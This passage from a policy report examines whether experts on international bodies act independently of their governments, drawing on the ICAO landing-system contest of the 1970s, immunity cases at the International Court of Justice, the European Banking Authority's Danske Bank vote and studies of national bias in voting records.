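The FAA evidently saw no conflict between its order and ICAO's rule, because it requires its members to read ICAO's directives. The order does not require members to vote for the cleared position, and its step-by-step schedule of preparations is only a guide. A member could present a US paper, listen to the objections and then give a sincere professional opinion. With few exceptions, the order also does not cover the working groups that do detailed work for the panels, so American experts may have more freedom there.

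Even so, the order treats the member as acting for the United States. It refers to departures that prevent "continued participation on behalf of the USG [US government]". A member who abandoned a position that several agencies had cleared would soon have to explain this to the officials who pay for the trip. The order covers only FAA employees and doesn't show how the other 192 member states treat their experts. But it does show that a government can accept the personal-capacity rule and still organise its expert's work much like a delegate's.

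### Choosing a landing system

The best-documented dispute over an ICAO panel's advice concerned the kind of equipment standard from which governments have most to gain. Since 1949 the international standard for landing in poor visibility had been the instrument landing system, whose radio beams mark a single path down to the runway. The system had only forty channels, and heavy snow, uneven ground and nearby buildings could disturb its signal. In April 1972 an ICAO conference adopted requirements for a successor and invited states to propose designs.

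The FAA's *National Plan for Development of the Microwave Landing System* (1978) gives the fullest account of what followed, though from the winning side. Australia, Britain, France, West Germany and the United States proposed systems in early 1973. ICAO's All Weather Operations Panel was to screen them and recommend one, and it set up a working group to compare them.

The two designs in dispute measured an aircraft's position differently. The American ground station swept a narrow microwave beam back and forth across the approach, and the aircraft calculated its angle from the time between passes. In the British system, the transmission appeared to move along a row of antennas. This changed the frequency the aircraft received, much as a siren's pitch changes when an ambulance drives past, and the size of the change gave the angle. The British design was named after this effect, the Doppler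 effect.

Several features of the panel's procedure favoured a technical decision. The working group agreed on its criteria, test requirements and the format for submissions before it called for final proposals. It met four times during 1976, in Braunschweig, Washington, The Hague and London, and allowed the competitors to improve their designs until 1 November. It dropped the French proposal because it was not a complete system. It considered the American and Australian proposals together because their signals were almost identical. The panel recommended the American and Australian technique in March 1977, at the end of a meeting that ran from 28 February to 18 March according to UTM (2017), a set of lecture slides from a Malaysian university.

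The FAA's account doesn't include the panel's vote count or how members from the competing countries voted. This is a serious gap, because a British expert's vote for the American design would have been good evidence that the experts were insulated from their governments. Votes for their own countries' designs would have been weaker evidence of government instruction, since the experts might have sincerely preferred systems they had worked on for years.

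Some indirect evidence suggests that the choice had technical merit. Of the six contractor teams the American government funded in 1972, four chose a scanning beam and two chose Doppler. The government then paid for two working models of each kind and compared them, with the help of more than a hundred specialists from government, manufacturers and users, before choosing the scanning beam. American firms would have gained from either choice, so national loyalty alone cannot explain its decision. However, the comparison was not wholly neutral, because Britain was already in the competition with Doppler, and choosing the same technique would have meant competing with the British directly. Australia's work on a nearly identical signal also counts in favour of the scanning beam.

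This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the panel's recommendation as merely a product of American influence, though it doesn't prove that the scanning beam was better than the British system.

### Thirteen months of campaigning

The Air Navigation Commission reviewed the panel's work and concluded that the panel had completed its task. It recommended that a worldwide meeting of states make the selection, rather than asking the Council to adopt the winning system straight away, and the Council called the meeting for April 1978. The decision passed from people who were supposed to judge for themselves to government delegations, and the competitors had more than a year in between to win support.

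The Council had suggested that the competing states demonstrate their systems at working airports. The United States did so at home and in Buenos Aires, Tegucigalpa, Kristiansand and Brussels. FAA's *TRSB Microwave Landing System Demonstration Program at Charleroi, Belgium* (1978) describes one of these visits. An FAA Boeing 727 carrying the equipment landed at Charleroi on 28 January 1978, and by 30 January engineers had installed the equipment and tested it in flight. Over the next few days, officials from Belgium, other European countries and NATO inspected the system and joined demonstration flights.

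The visit had modest results as an experiment. Rain, snow and poor visibility often prevented the ground instruments from tracking the aircraft. When tracking worked, the system's left-right guidance met ICAO's accuracy limits, but the engineers could not accurately assess its vertical guidance. The visit also showed that a small team could install a working system within days. It gave foreign officials a favourable experience of one competitor's product shortly before they had to vote. The FAA openly listed giving these officials direct knowledge of the system as one of its aims.

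Britain campaigned too. In November 1977 a minister told Parliament that Britain and the United States had agreed on comparative trials with neutral observers at several airports, including Kennedy in New York (Hansard, 1977). This was a sensible way to settle a technical disagreement, but it did not end the quarrel. By March 1978 a British member of parliament was accusing the American authorities of "misrepresentation" of the British system. The minister who replied did not address the charge directly, but said that tests were showing British equipment to be technically superior and promised government help with production if it won (Hansard, 1978).

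American politicians also had complaints. A House of Representatives subcommittee held three days of hearings, published as the House Committee on Government Operations' *FAA procurement of a microwave landing system* (1978). Aviation Week (1978) reported that the hearings revealed that an American lobbyist had worked against the FAA's choice while employed by Plessey, the company that developed the British equipment.

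GAO's *Questions relating to the Development of the Microwave Landing System* (1978) found that no US government representative had made economic concessions in return for votes, and that the FAA kept a separate account for promoting its system. The finding about concessions deserves some weight because GAO worked for Congress, not the FAA, and criticised the FAA's programme on other grounds. However, it does not cover what companies may have offered.

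The outcome was still uncertain two days before the vote, when Aviation Week (1978) reported that the German system's appeal to developing countries might cause a deadlock. On 19 April the delegations chose the scanning beam by secret ballot. Thirty-nine states voted for it, 24 voted against and eight abstained, according to figures that Baroness Stedman, a British minister, gave the House of Lords (Hansard). The scanning beam therefore had the support of 55 per cent of the 71 states present and 62 per cent of those that did not abstain.

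Several members of the Lords suspected American companies of improper pressure, and one asked whether the aircraft maker Lockheed had masterminded the result. They offered no evidence, and Stedman did not endorse the charge. Her own complaint was narrower and more useful because an engineer of any nationality could check it. She said the debate had relied on computer simulations that nobody had fully validated against the British design. She also said that all the technical advice Britain had received supported the British system.

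So each government's advisers preferred that government's design, and they could do so honestly. Engineers know the strengths of equipment they have built and are more likely to notice the weaknesses of a rival's. They may also disagree about which qualities matter most, such as low cost at small airports or accuracy at busy ones. Delegations from other countries therefore had good reason to discount both sides' advice.

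Britain had lost a similar contest in 1959, when an ICAO conference recommended an American navigation aid over the British Decca system and the British delegation withdrew its proposal in protest (Hansard, 1959). The government accepted its 1978 defeat more calmly. Stedman pointed out that the vote had settled only the type of system and that British manufacturers could still compete to supply it. This probably made the loss easier to take, because a company that loses a contest over a standard can often still sell products that meet it.

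The panel succeeded in one respect, because a majority of states accepted its recommendation after a hard campaign against it. But their reasons cannot be determined from the ballot. Some delegations may have trusted the panel, while others may have liked the demonstrations or wanted good relations with Washington. Secrecy protected delegations from pressure by other countries, but it also makes it impossible to tell from the ballot which states followed their own interests.

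Later events do not settle the technical argument either. The Council approved the choice, and ICAO wrote the new system into its annex on aeronautical telecommunications, but airports were slow to need it. Staats (1978), Congress's chief auditor, reported in *Status of the Federal Aviation Administration's Microwave Landing System* that airlines and other users expected the existing equipment to meet all but the most demanding needs through the 1990s. ICAO eventually turned to satellite guidance. Daly, who covered its 1995 meeting for the magazine Flight International, wrote that the meeting left states free to pursue the systems they preferred. By then satellite guidance threatened to replace any microwave system, whether British or American.

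Ironically, Britain became one of the technology's main supporters. Aviation Today's *Editor's Note* (2003) explained why the British were still investing heavily in a landing system that ICAO had dropped. Engineers Australia's *INTERSCAN Microwave Landing System* credits Australia's success to "superior design and technological diplomacy". That seems a fair description of how the contest worked, though nobody can now say how much each factor contributed.

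### What national preparation contributes

Defenders of the American approach could reply that an expert without government backing would have little to offer. The landing system contest supports that argument. The panel compared designs that national programmes had built and flown, and Staats put the expected research and development cost of the American programme alone at between $182 million and $192 million. A panel of independent professors could have studied the theory of scanning beams, but it would have depended on governments and their contractors for nearly all the test results.

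Preparation at home can also expose problems that a single specialist would miss. The new landing system had to serve both military and civil aircraft in the United States, so the FAA needed to consult the armed forces before it agreed to a signal. Otherwise, an expert in airport equipment might accept a design that worked very well for airlines but was unusable on ships. Under the FAA's order, members should coordinate partly to make sure that all relevant technical information and expertise is available.

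The third advantage is that governments are more likely to apply a standard they have checked in advance. If American regulators discover only after adoption that they cannot comply, they will file a difference, and pilots will face one rule in the United States and another elsewhere. It is better to hear the objection while the panel is still drafting. ICAO consults every government between the Commission's two reviews for the same reason, although by then the text is harder to change.

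These arguments strongly support sending an expert to Montreal with good data and a clear account of national problems, but they give much less support to assigning the expert a national position to defend. Instructions on what to conclude do not make the expert's test results more useful to a panel. The results are more useful if the other members believe that the expert would also have reported bad ones.

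The 1970s contest separated the two roles to some extent. States submitted the proposals and paid for the tests, and the panel judged the proposals against criteria it had agreed beforehand. But nothing in the FAA's account suggests that experts from the competing countries stood aside from the final recommendation. Like the Mandates Commission, the panel could have questioned these experts and then left the choice to others, in this case members from countries without a competing system. It might have had trouble finding enough such members, since the countries with the most expertise in landing systems were often the ones building them.

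For ordinary panel work, governments could have an adviser present the national position, leaving the panel member free to weigh it with everything else the panel hears. The FAA already sends advisers who can speak but not vote, so this would be easy for the United States. It would be harder for a small country that can afford to send only one person. Industry bodies have the same difficulty. The controllers' federation cannot pay its representatives, and Perks reports that its volunteers spend from two weeks to more than six months a year on the work.

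An easier change would be for the order to state that a member may depart from a cleared position if the evidence at the meeting supports a different one. The order neither forbids nor permits this. An official who read it together with ICAO's directives could reasonably conclude that a member's professional opinion takes precedence over the cleared position, but an official hoping for promotion might want explicit written permission.

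## Rules that protect members after appointment

A government that dislikes an expert's conclusions can give the expert orders, refuse to pay for travel, block a promotion or, at worst, arrest the expert. Treaties and rules of procedure guard against several of these pressures, but most of the safeguards do little to protect the expert's career at home.

Four sets of rules are detailed enough to compare. The UN human rights treaty bodies have the United Nations' *Guidelines on the independence and impartiality of members* (2012), known as the Addis Ababa guidelines after the city where the committees' chairs agreed them. The Radio Regulations Board, whose elected specialists settle questions about countries' use of radio frequencies, works under the constitution of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Health experts serve under the World Health Organization's *Regulations for Expert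 Advisory Panels and Committees*. The continental shelf commission has its own rules of procedure, and this report cites the 2008 version. The commission issued a new version in October 2024, according to the United Nations' *Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf (CLCS)*, but it cannot change its rules on nationality and expenses, which come from the law of the sea treaty.

| Safeguard | Human rights treaty bodies | Radio Regulations Board | WHO expert committees | Continental shelf commission |
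|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on instructions | Yes, in the guidelines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Matching duty on states | Not binding | Yes | None in the regulations | None in the rules |
| Member's own country | Member stays out | Member does not intervene | Member discloses conflicts of interest | Member is kept off the subcommission but may vote in the full commission |
| Term | Four years, usually renewable | About four years, renewable once | One meeting at a time | Five years, renewable |
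| Who pays | UN allowance for meetings | ITU covers expenses | WHO covers travel and a daily allowance | Nominating state |

### Orders from home

The WHO regulations contain a typical ban on instructions. Members serve the organisation exclusively and may not "request or receive" instructions from any government or outside authority. Such a rule gives an expert a respectable reason to refuse an order and makes the order embarrassing if it leaks. It does not affect the sympathetic nominees described earlier, because they need no instructions.

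The word "receive" also puts the duty on the wrong person. If the rule is read literally, an expert who answers a telephone call from the minister breaks it, but the minister does not. A matching duty on states corrects this. *Radio Regulations Board (RRB)*, which Moron wrote as a member of the board, traces the ITU's version to a 1947 conference in Atlantic City. The conference created the board's eleven-member predecessor, the International Frequency Registration Board, and called its members "custodians of an international public trust". It barred them from taking instructions and asked governments not to try to influence them. The ITU's Secretary-General had no authority over them.

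The ITU's current constitution keeps both duties. If a government pressures a board member, other governments can object to its conduct without accusing the member of anything. But they must first learn of the pressure, and the constitution sets no penalty for it.

The Addis Ababa guidelines state that members must be free from pressure by their own or any other state. The chairs of the committees wrote the guidelines, so the guidelines cannot bind governments, and they bind members only as far as each committee adopts them. The UN's Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, which inspects places of detention, wrote them into Rule 15 of its rules, which requires members to be independent and to appear so to "a reasonable observer". The Committee against Torture issued a statement on the guidelines at its fiftieth session and amended its rules.

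The guidelines go further than most such texts by treating a member's ties to the executive branch as a threat to independence. Yet six years after the chairs agreed on them, almost a third of treaty body members still had such ties, according to the Geneva Academy's count described earlier. A committee can ask a member to avoid activities that look incompatible with the role, but it cannot choose a replacement.

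### Cases involving a member's own country

Under the Addis Ababa guidelines, members take no part when the committee examines a report from their own country or a complaint against it, the situations that most obviously test their loyalty. This recusal protects the member as well as the committee, since a government has little reason to blame its national for a finding that person had no part in.

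The recusal rule does not cover cases about the allies or rivals of a member's country. It also cannot help when a committee interprets a treaty article for all countries at once, because every member's government has an interest in the result and recusing them all would leave nobody to decide.

The continental shelf commission applies a weaker form of recusal. Members who are nationals of the claimant state, or who gave it technical advice, cannot sit on the seven-member subcommission. But they may take part as full members when the whole commission considers the subcommission's draft. Approval takes two-thirds of those voting, or fourteen votes if all 21 members vote, so the claimant's national would have the deciding vote if thirteen others supported the draft.

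The 2008 rules are even more lenient towards members from neighbouring countries. If a member's country may have a border dispute with the claimant, the commission must consider this possible conflict of interest when it picks a subcommission's seven members, but it does not have to exclude that member. A practical reason for leniency is that each exclusion leaves someone else with a second claim to examine, since the rules normally allow three subcommissions to work at once and the commission has only 21 members.

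Members of the Radio Regulations Board must not intervene in decisions that directly concern their own country's administration. Unlike the rule in the law of the sea treaty, this one covers the final decision as well as the preparation.

### Immunity and the Mazilu case

The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects "experts on missions", people who do a job for the UN without being on its staff. Section 22 gives them the privileges and immunities they need to work independently, including immunity from arrest, from seizure of their papers, and from lawsuits over what they say or write in the course of the work. It was uncertain whether these protections applied against an expert's own government until Romania's conduct forced a decision.

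The International Court of Justice's *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention* (1989) describes the case of Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian whom his government had nominated to a UN sub-commission of human rights experts. He took his seat in 1984, and the next year the sub-commission asked him to write a report on human rights and youth. When the sub-commission met in August 1987, Mazilu was absent and it had not received his report. Romania's mission in Geneva said he had suffered a heart attack.

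Mazilu later gave the UN a different account in his letters. He wrote that he had been in hospital twice, but had also been made to retire from his government posts. He said he was willing to come to Geneva for consultations, but the Romanian authorities would not give him a travel permit. In 1988 he wrote that foreign ministry officials had asked him to give up the report voluntarily. He had refused, and he complained of strong pressure on himself and his family.

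By then Mazilu's term on the sub-commission had run out, and another Romanian had taken a seat on it. Mazilu remained its special rapporteur, the person in charge of the study, and the sub-commission still wanted his report. It asked the UN Secretary-General to help find him. Romania answered that any UN investigation in Bucharest would interfere in its internal affairs. It also argued that the convention protected an expert only in the country of the mission and on the journey there, and that Mazilu therefore had no immunity at home.

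In May 1989 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked the International Court of Justice whether the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protected Dumitru Mazilu, a rapporteur for a UN human rights sub-commission. In a unanimous advisory opinion on 15 December 1989, the Court held that a rapporteur is an expert on mission whether or not the work involves travel. It also held that the protection applies against the expert's own state, unless that state has validly opted out of this part of the convention. The Court found that Mazilu had kept his status despite his illness and the expiry of his seat on the sub-commission.

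This was an important gain for experts in general, because most live and do much of their work in the country that nominated them. Under Romania's reading, they would have had the least protection from the government most able to harm them.

The Court's advisory opinion secured much less for Mazilu. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and the Council had asked only whether Section 22 applied to him, so the Court did not decide which immunities he was entitled to or whether Romania had violated them. The section's list also does not include a right to a passport, which he had needed most. He had already sent his report to the UN through various channels before the ruling, and the UN circulated it in July 1989. Romania objected that since his illness he had lacked the intellectual capacity to write an objective report.

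A revolution overthrew the Romanian government on 22 December 1989, one week after the Court's opinion. Mazilu became one of the leaders of the National Salvation Front, which took power, and resigned the following month. The revolution therefore did more to free him than the Court did, and nobody can know whether the old government would have complied with the opinion.

The second case concerned Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who was the UN's rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. Companies sued him for defamation in Malaysia after he commented on the country's courts in a magazine interview. According to the Court's announcement, reproduced in a student handout by Kentucky YMCA (2015), the Court advised on 29 April 1999, by fourteen votes to one, that he was immune from legal process for his comments. It added that Malaysian judges should have settled the question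 of immunity at the outset. An early decision matters because years of legal fees can deter experts from speaking, even if they would eventually win.

Neither opinion protected experts' ordinary jobs. Mazilu lost his government posts, and Section 22 does not mention employment. A government can punish an expert by promoting someone else instead, without attracting the Court's attention.

### Terms and pay

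A fixed term prevents a government from removing an expert halfway through an awkward inquiry. This protection is weak in the WHO system. The Director-General chooses the members of each expert committee from a standing panel, for a single meeting. Panel members serve for up to four years, but the Director-General may end an appointment early if the organisation's interests require it, and must then report this to the Executive Board. An expert's own government cannot dismiss them, but it can complain to the Director-General.

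When a term is renewable, the nominator regains influence over the member as the term nears its end, as the elections to the treaty bodies showed. The ITU reduces this influence by allowing board members only one re-election, so members in their second term no longer need the nominator's support to stay on. A single, longer term would remove that need altogether, but the board would lose its most experienced members, and they would still need jobs afterwards.

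Pay is harder to arrange, because it requires governments to give the organisation money. The ITU paid the full-time members of its old frequency board from its own budget, which Moron describes as supporting their independence. Lyall (1992), in *The International Frequency Registration Board*, discussed a proposal to replace the five members the board had by the early 1990s with nine part-timers, and found the arguments finely balanced. The ITU moved to a part-time board, whose members meet several times a year and keep the title of custodians. But part-time members need another income, and in radio regulation the most likely employers include national regulators and telecommunications companies.

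The continental shelf commission shows how a nominator's control of expenses can unintentionally affect the work. According to a letter from the United Nations (2010), the commission met for four weeks in 2004 and thirteen in 2009. Some members said they could not join new subcommissions because their governments had approved travel before anyone knew who would be appointed. In their view, only members with funding for the whole session were really available. The commission was supposed to choose a balanced group suited to each claim, but governments' travel budgets had already limited whom it could choose.

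The same arrangement would let a government keep its geologist away from an ally's claim by approving three weeks in New York instead of five. The letter contains no example of this. Members blamed a workload that states had not foreseen, which is plausible given how fast the workload grew.

In 2006 the commission proposed that the UN's regular budget cover its members' pay and expenses while they examined claims, and later repeated the proposal. A trust fund helps members from developing countries, but it depends on voluntary contributions. The UN secretariat suggested that states could instead pay fixed shares of the cost, as they do for the law of the sea tribunal, which would give all members the same conditions of service.

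### The European Banking Authority

The European Banking Authority (EBA) is a test of what a written duty of independence can do on its own. The EBA checks whether national bank supervisors in the European Union do their job, and its Board of Supervisors consists of the heads of those same national authorities. Article 42 of the EBA's founding law is, on paper, as strong as the ITU's rule. It requires board members to act independently in the sole interest of the Union, forbids them to take instructions from anyone, and prohibits governments and other public bodies from trying to influence them.

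In 2018 the European Commission asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) to investigate the Danish and Estonian supervisors. About €200 billion in suspicious transactions had passed through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. EBA staff found four breaches of EU law by the two authorities. A panel of the EBA's chairperson and six board members from other countries then sent a draft finding to the full board.

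The board met on 16 April 2019. According to the minutes, the European Banking Authority's *Board of Supervisors meeting* (2019), the Danish and Estonian members presented their own defence and criticised the investigation. They then voted on the finding, which the board rejected. The public did not learn how each country had voted until October 2021. Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA's Proposal* (2021) reports that thirteen authorities, including the two accused, voted against the finding, twelve abstained, and only France voted in favour.

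Recusal would not have changed the result, because the finding would still have lost by eleven to one without the Danish and Estonian votes. The vote also means that at least five of the six board members on the panel did not support the panel's own draft.

Members gave legal reasons for this. The European Banking Authority's *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law* (2019), a letter to the Commission, explains that a number of them accepted, with hindsight, that supervision had failed. They did not think the failings broke EU law, because the relevant duties were not "clear and unconditional". The minutes also record worries about judging events from 2007 to 2014 by later standards, and complaints from some panel members about the short deadline. An independent lawyer might reasonably have accepted these arguments. The board also did not protect national authorities every time.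 In 2018 it had found a breach over Malta's supervision of Pilatus Bank, even though the Maltese member voted.

The European Court of Auditors, which examines EU bodies' work, found written evidence that people had lobbied panel members while the panel was considering the Danske draft. It did not publicly identify those people, but it recommended rules to stop other board members from lobbying the panel. It concluded that national interests had influenced the EBA's decisions. Pervenche Berès, the European Parliament's negotiator on reform of the EBA, thought the supervisors wanted to "bury the scandal and protect each other", according to the French Socialist Delegation's *Danske Bank the scandal proves the urgent need of independent authorities*. Berès had previously proposed an executive board with independent members, so the case suited her argument.

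According to the minutes, some members remarked that similar criticism could be made of other supervisors whose banks had failed or broken the rules. This suggests that all the supervisors shared an interest in the outcome, since any of them might one day be accused. Such an interest can affect votes without instructions from any government, and recusal cannot remove it because every voter has it. The voting record cannot show whether members acted from this interest or from sincere legal doubt, since both lead to the same vote.

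The EU tightened the recusal rule in January 2020. Before then, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Banking Authority's refusal to grant public access*, the EBA barred members with a "material" conflict from voting unless the conflict came from the authority they worked for. Members must now stay out of the discussion and the vote when a proposed finding concerns any authority in their own country. The EBA had argued that the Maltese member had no conflict in the Pilatus case because the accused body was a different Maltese agency. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, replied that the risk came from the incentive to protect national interests, whichever agency was accused.

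The EU made a larger change when it designed its Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which was established by law in 2024 and began work in Frankfurt in 2025. The authority's executive board consists of a chair and five full-time members, none of whom can run a national authority at the same time. From 2028, this board will make the decisions about the banks the authority supervises directly. National supervisors sit on a separate general board, which can comment on the executive board's draft decisions and still has a large part in writing common standards.

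This design removes the conflict of interest that recusal could not, because the people deciding a case no longer come from authorities whose own cases might be next. Governments still have a say in who the members are, since the Council of the EU appoints them with the European Parliament's approval. There is no record yet of how the executive board treats a large bank whose government wants to protect it.

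### The dispute over secret votes

The EBA at first refused to release the votes in the Danske and Pilatus cases. It argued that publication would expose board members to pressure from banks and others, and that members had to be able to speak without feeling bound by expectations to follow national interests. It pointed out that its board members, unlike ministers in the EU's Council, are not there to represent their countries. On this view, secrecy makes the ban on instructions workable because a government cannot easily punish a vote it never learns about.

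The Ombudsman did not accept this. She found the EBA's evidence of outside pressure too weak, and was worried that officials with a legal duty of independence might be unable to withstand it. Her stronger argument was that members facing an adverse finding can themselves lobby their colleagues, and are more likely to succeed if the public never sees who gave way. The EBA eventually released both records because of the auditors' suspicions about lobbying, but maintained that these cases were exceptional.

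How well secrecy protects members depends largely on who can see their votes. The EBA recorded votes by country but kept the record from the public. The continental shelf commission's 2008 rules provided for private meetings and votes by show of hands. Under such rules, members can see how their colleagues vote and tell their governments, so the secrecy mainly keeps votes from researchers, journalists and others who might detect bias.

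A truly anonymous ballot would protect members much better. A government could not check whether a member had voted as it demanded, so its threats and promises would be less useful. The protection fails if the vote is unanimous, because the total then reveals how everyone voted. Anonymity would also give equal protection to members who follow their government's orders, and it would prevent anyone from measuring national bias in experts' votes, which requires knowing how each expert voted.

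WHO avoids part of the problem by forbidding votes on scientific questions. Dissenting experts may have their views and reasons recorded in the report, but may not sign their contributions. Readers can judge the argument without knowing who made it, although they may easily guess if the committee is small. Another weakness is that the Director-General can draw the chair's attention to a statement that might harm the interests of WHO or a member state, and the chair may delete it without consulting the other experts.

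The Radio Regulations Board is more open, with minutes that attribute remarks to members by name. The ITU sends the minutes to every member government and posts them online, as it did with the *Minutes of the 99th meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025). Governments can see what their nationals said, but so can everyone else, including governments on the other side of a dispute, so a member who bends an argument to suit one country does so publicly.

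One compromise would be to publish named votes after a delay. The Danske votes came out two and a half years late, too late to help anyone lobby the board but soon enough for outsiders to examine them. A delay that outlasts the member's term would also keep the vote out of any decision on reappointment. It would protect an expert who returns to a ministry less, because the same superiors may still be in charge when the votes are published.

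## What voting records show

Some international bodies publish how their members voted, and researchers have searched those records for national leanings. The studies cover one UN committee of independent experts, several courts, a review in which governments judge each other, and the judges in two winter sports. Most found that people favour their own country, or countries like it, on at least some questions. On the UN committee, though, this favouritism seldom changed the result.

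### Comparing members with their colleagues

A judge who sides with their own country in 60 per cent of its cases may be biased, or the country may have had the better argument that often. Researchers therefore compare the judge with colleagues who heard the same cases. If the colleagues sided with the country 40 per cent of the time, the judge favoured it by 20 percentage points more than they did.

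Part of that gap may be temperament. Suppose that in cases about other countries the judge sides with the government 50 per cent of the time and colleagues do so 38 per cent of the time. The judge is then 12 points more lenient towards governments in general, and only the remainder concerns the judge's own country:

(60 − 40) − (50 − 38) = 8 percentage points

Chance could easily produce a gap this large. If the 60 per cent comes from 20 cases, its standard error (the typical error from having so few cases) is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. Reducing the error to 4 points would take 150 cases. Few countries appear before an international body that often, so researchers usually pool many members. The pooled average is more reliable, but it can hide a few partisans among many impartial members.

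The method works badly under some of the safeguards described earlier. Recusal removes the cases in which a bias towards home would be easiest to see. Consensus leaves no votes to analyse, and the record does not show whether a member persuaded colleagues to soften a draft beforehand. The method also cannot detect a leaning that everyone shares. If all eighteen members of a committee were ten points too lenient towards governments, every gap between them would still be zero. The bank supervisors who voted down the Danske finding may have shared such a leaning.

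Even a clear gap does not show what caused it. The judge may have obeyed an order or worried about reappointment, or the government may have nominated someone who already agreed with it.

### Rich countries and asylum cases

Of these bodies, the Human Rights Committee is the most similar to a technical committee of independent experts. It reviews governments' reports and decides complaints from individuals, and members may publish separate opinions only on the complaints. Members do not take part in complaints against their own country, so researchers have to look for indirect signs of national influence.

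In *Voting Patterns and Diversity of Backgrounds in the United Nations Human Rights Committee*, Shikhelman (2025) asked whether a country's record on a particular right affects how its nationals vote on that right. For instance, a member from a country with a free press might defend free speech more readily or take it for granted. The working paper for the article covers all 571 decisions on the merits between 1997 and 2013 and their 8,317 individual votes. Shikhelman counted a vote as favouring the state only if the member found no violation at all, which was the case for 16 per cent of votes.

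She then estimated how each member's background changed the odds of such a vote. Most versions of her analysis adjust for how the majority voted, which has much the same effect as comparing members with colleagues on the same case. Some also adjust for each member's general leniency.

She found no strong link between the record of a member's home country and the member's votes on most rights, but for some rights the test was too weak to detect one. When she analysed each subject separately, she had only 16 usable votes on freedom of assembly and 17 on women's rights. On fair trials, members from countries with independent courts leaned towards the accused state in one analysis and against it in another. The scores for most rights also had only three possible values, so they could not show small differences between countries.

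Immigration and asylum were the clear exception. Members from countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, sided with the accused state more often than their colleagues. In the separate analysis of 774 votes in these cases, members from OECD countries had about 3.6 times the odds of voting for the state. Her coefficients imply the following chances of a vote for the state when it scores zero on the human rights index she used. A better score raises all four figures.

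| How the majority voted | Chance that a member from outside the OECD votes for the state | Chance that a member from an OECD country does |
|---|---|---|
| Against the state | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| For the state | 82% | 94% |

A Committee member's vote depends far more on how the majority voted than on whether the member comes from a rich country. This is partly because members who write no separate opinion appear to agree with the majority even if they had doubts.

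The immigration result is convincing because it also appears when Shikhelman compares each member's votes in immigration cases with the same member's votes in other cases. This comparison does not treat generally lenient members as biased for being lenient in asylum cases too. Members from OECD countries still sided with the state more often in immigration cases than their other votes would predict, and their odds of doing so were about three times as high.

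Shikhelman also found that Committee members from OECD countries favoured states more often in general, but this result is less secure. It disappears in her fullest analysis, which allows for differences between individual members. That is weak evidence against the result, because a country seldom joins the OECD while its national is on the Committee, so comparing each member's votes at different times shows little about the effect of coming from an OECD country.

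In 2013 the Committee considered the case of Shakeel, a Christian priest from Pakistan whom Canada had refused asylum. The majority found that deporting him would violate his rights. Seven members disagreed, arguing that he had not shown anything irregular or arbitrary in how the Canadian authorities reached their decision. By Shikhelman's count, six of the seven came from OECD countries.

A lawyer from any country could sincerely hold that view. But members from countries that receive many asylum seekers also had reason to favor it, because a ruling against Canada could later help someone challenge their own governments. Recusal would have excluded only a Canadian member. Shikhelman suggests that members may vote this way because they honestly believe it is the law or because they want to be reappointed, and her data cannot separate the two.

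### How often a leaning changes the decision

Shikhelman's earlier article, *Geopolitics and Culture in the United Nations Human Rights Committee*, found some geographical and political voting patterns but concluded that they usually did not affect the Committee's final decision. Her later figures help to explain why. The Committee decided 65.5 per cent of the complaints without any separate opinion, and five or more members wrote separately in fewer than 4 per cent. If four of fifteen participating members dissent, a single partisan cannot reverse the result, because four more members would have to change sides.

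This is less reassuring for asylum cases. Almost half the members in the period came from OECD countries, so a leaning they shared could decide a close case. That did not happen in Shakeel's case, but the same group could have won if the Committee had split slightly differently.

Voting patterns also don't show what happens before the vote. One member, working with the UN secretariat, drafts the decision on each complaint, and the Committee does not disclose which member. Shikhelman thinks colleagues may be reluctant to depart from the draft, although she has no direct evidence of this. If she is right, a biased draft could lead to a unanimous decision, and the voting record would show no sign of the bias.

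In her earlier research, she found that members with a background in government or diplomacy were less likely than others to vote for the accused state, contrary to the usual suspicion of officials. This might be because former officials know how ministries excuse themselves. However, she classified members by their careers before election, so the finding does not show how members behave while still on a government's payroll.

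Another of her articles, *Diversity and Decision-Making in International Judicial Institutions* (Shikhelman 2017), supports the immigration result. Shikhelman tested whether members' region, sex, profession and legal system affected their votes. The strongest pattern was that Western members favoured Western states in immigration cases, while background made no significant difference on most other issues. Because this study also used the Committee's votes, it does not independently confirm the immigration result.

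### Judges who hear their own country's cases

The International Court of Justice does not require judges to withdraw when their own country is a party, and a country with no national on the bench may appoint a judge for the case. Researchers can therefore measure directly how judges vote in cases involving their own country, which they cannot do for the Human Rights Committee because its members recuse themselves from such cases.

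Studies of voting records have repeatedly found that judges favour their home states. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them and states about as rich as their own. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, found strong evidence of the same preference for the home or appointing state in cases from 2005 to 2016. They also found strong evidence that judges favour states that share their country's majority language.

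Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, looked for alliances among judges instead of home bias. He used their votes in non-unanimous decisions up to January 2023 to place them on a scale, with judges who often voted together close to each other. He then compared this scale with one earlier researchers had built from governments' votes in the UN General Assembly. The main division in both was between pro-Western and anti-Western positions, and judges from countries further apart on the Assembly scale were more likely to disagree in court. His method leaves out unanimous decisions, so it exaggerates how divided the Court is as a whole.

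Home bias need not change many outcomes. Suppose a dispute between two countries is heard by one judge from each and thirteen neutral judges. If the two national judges each vote for their own country, their votes cancel out and the other thirteen decide. The alignment Dyevre found is harder to offset, because several judges may lean towards the same country without any of them coming from it.

The findings for the European Court of Human Rights are different. Erik Voeten's 2008 study, as Shikhelman summarises it, found no evidence of geopolitical bias, but it did find that judges from former socialist countries were more likely to vote against their own states and less likely to side with other former socialist states. Nationality clearly mattered to these judges, but it did not make them serve their governments. Pooled averages can hide such effects. If half the judges on a court are too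 kind to their own countries and the other half are equally harsh, the average bias is zero.

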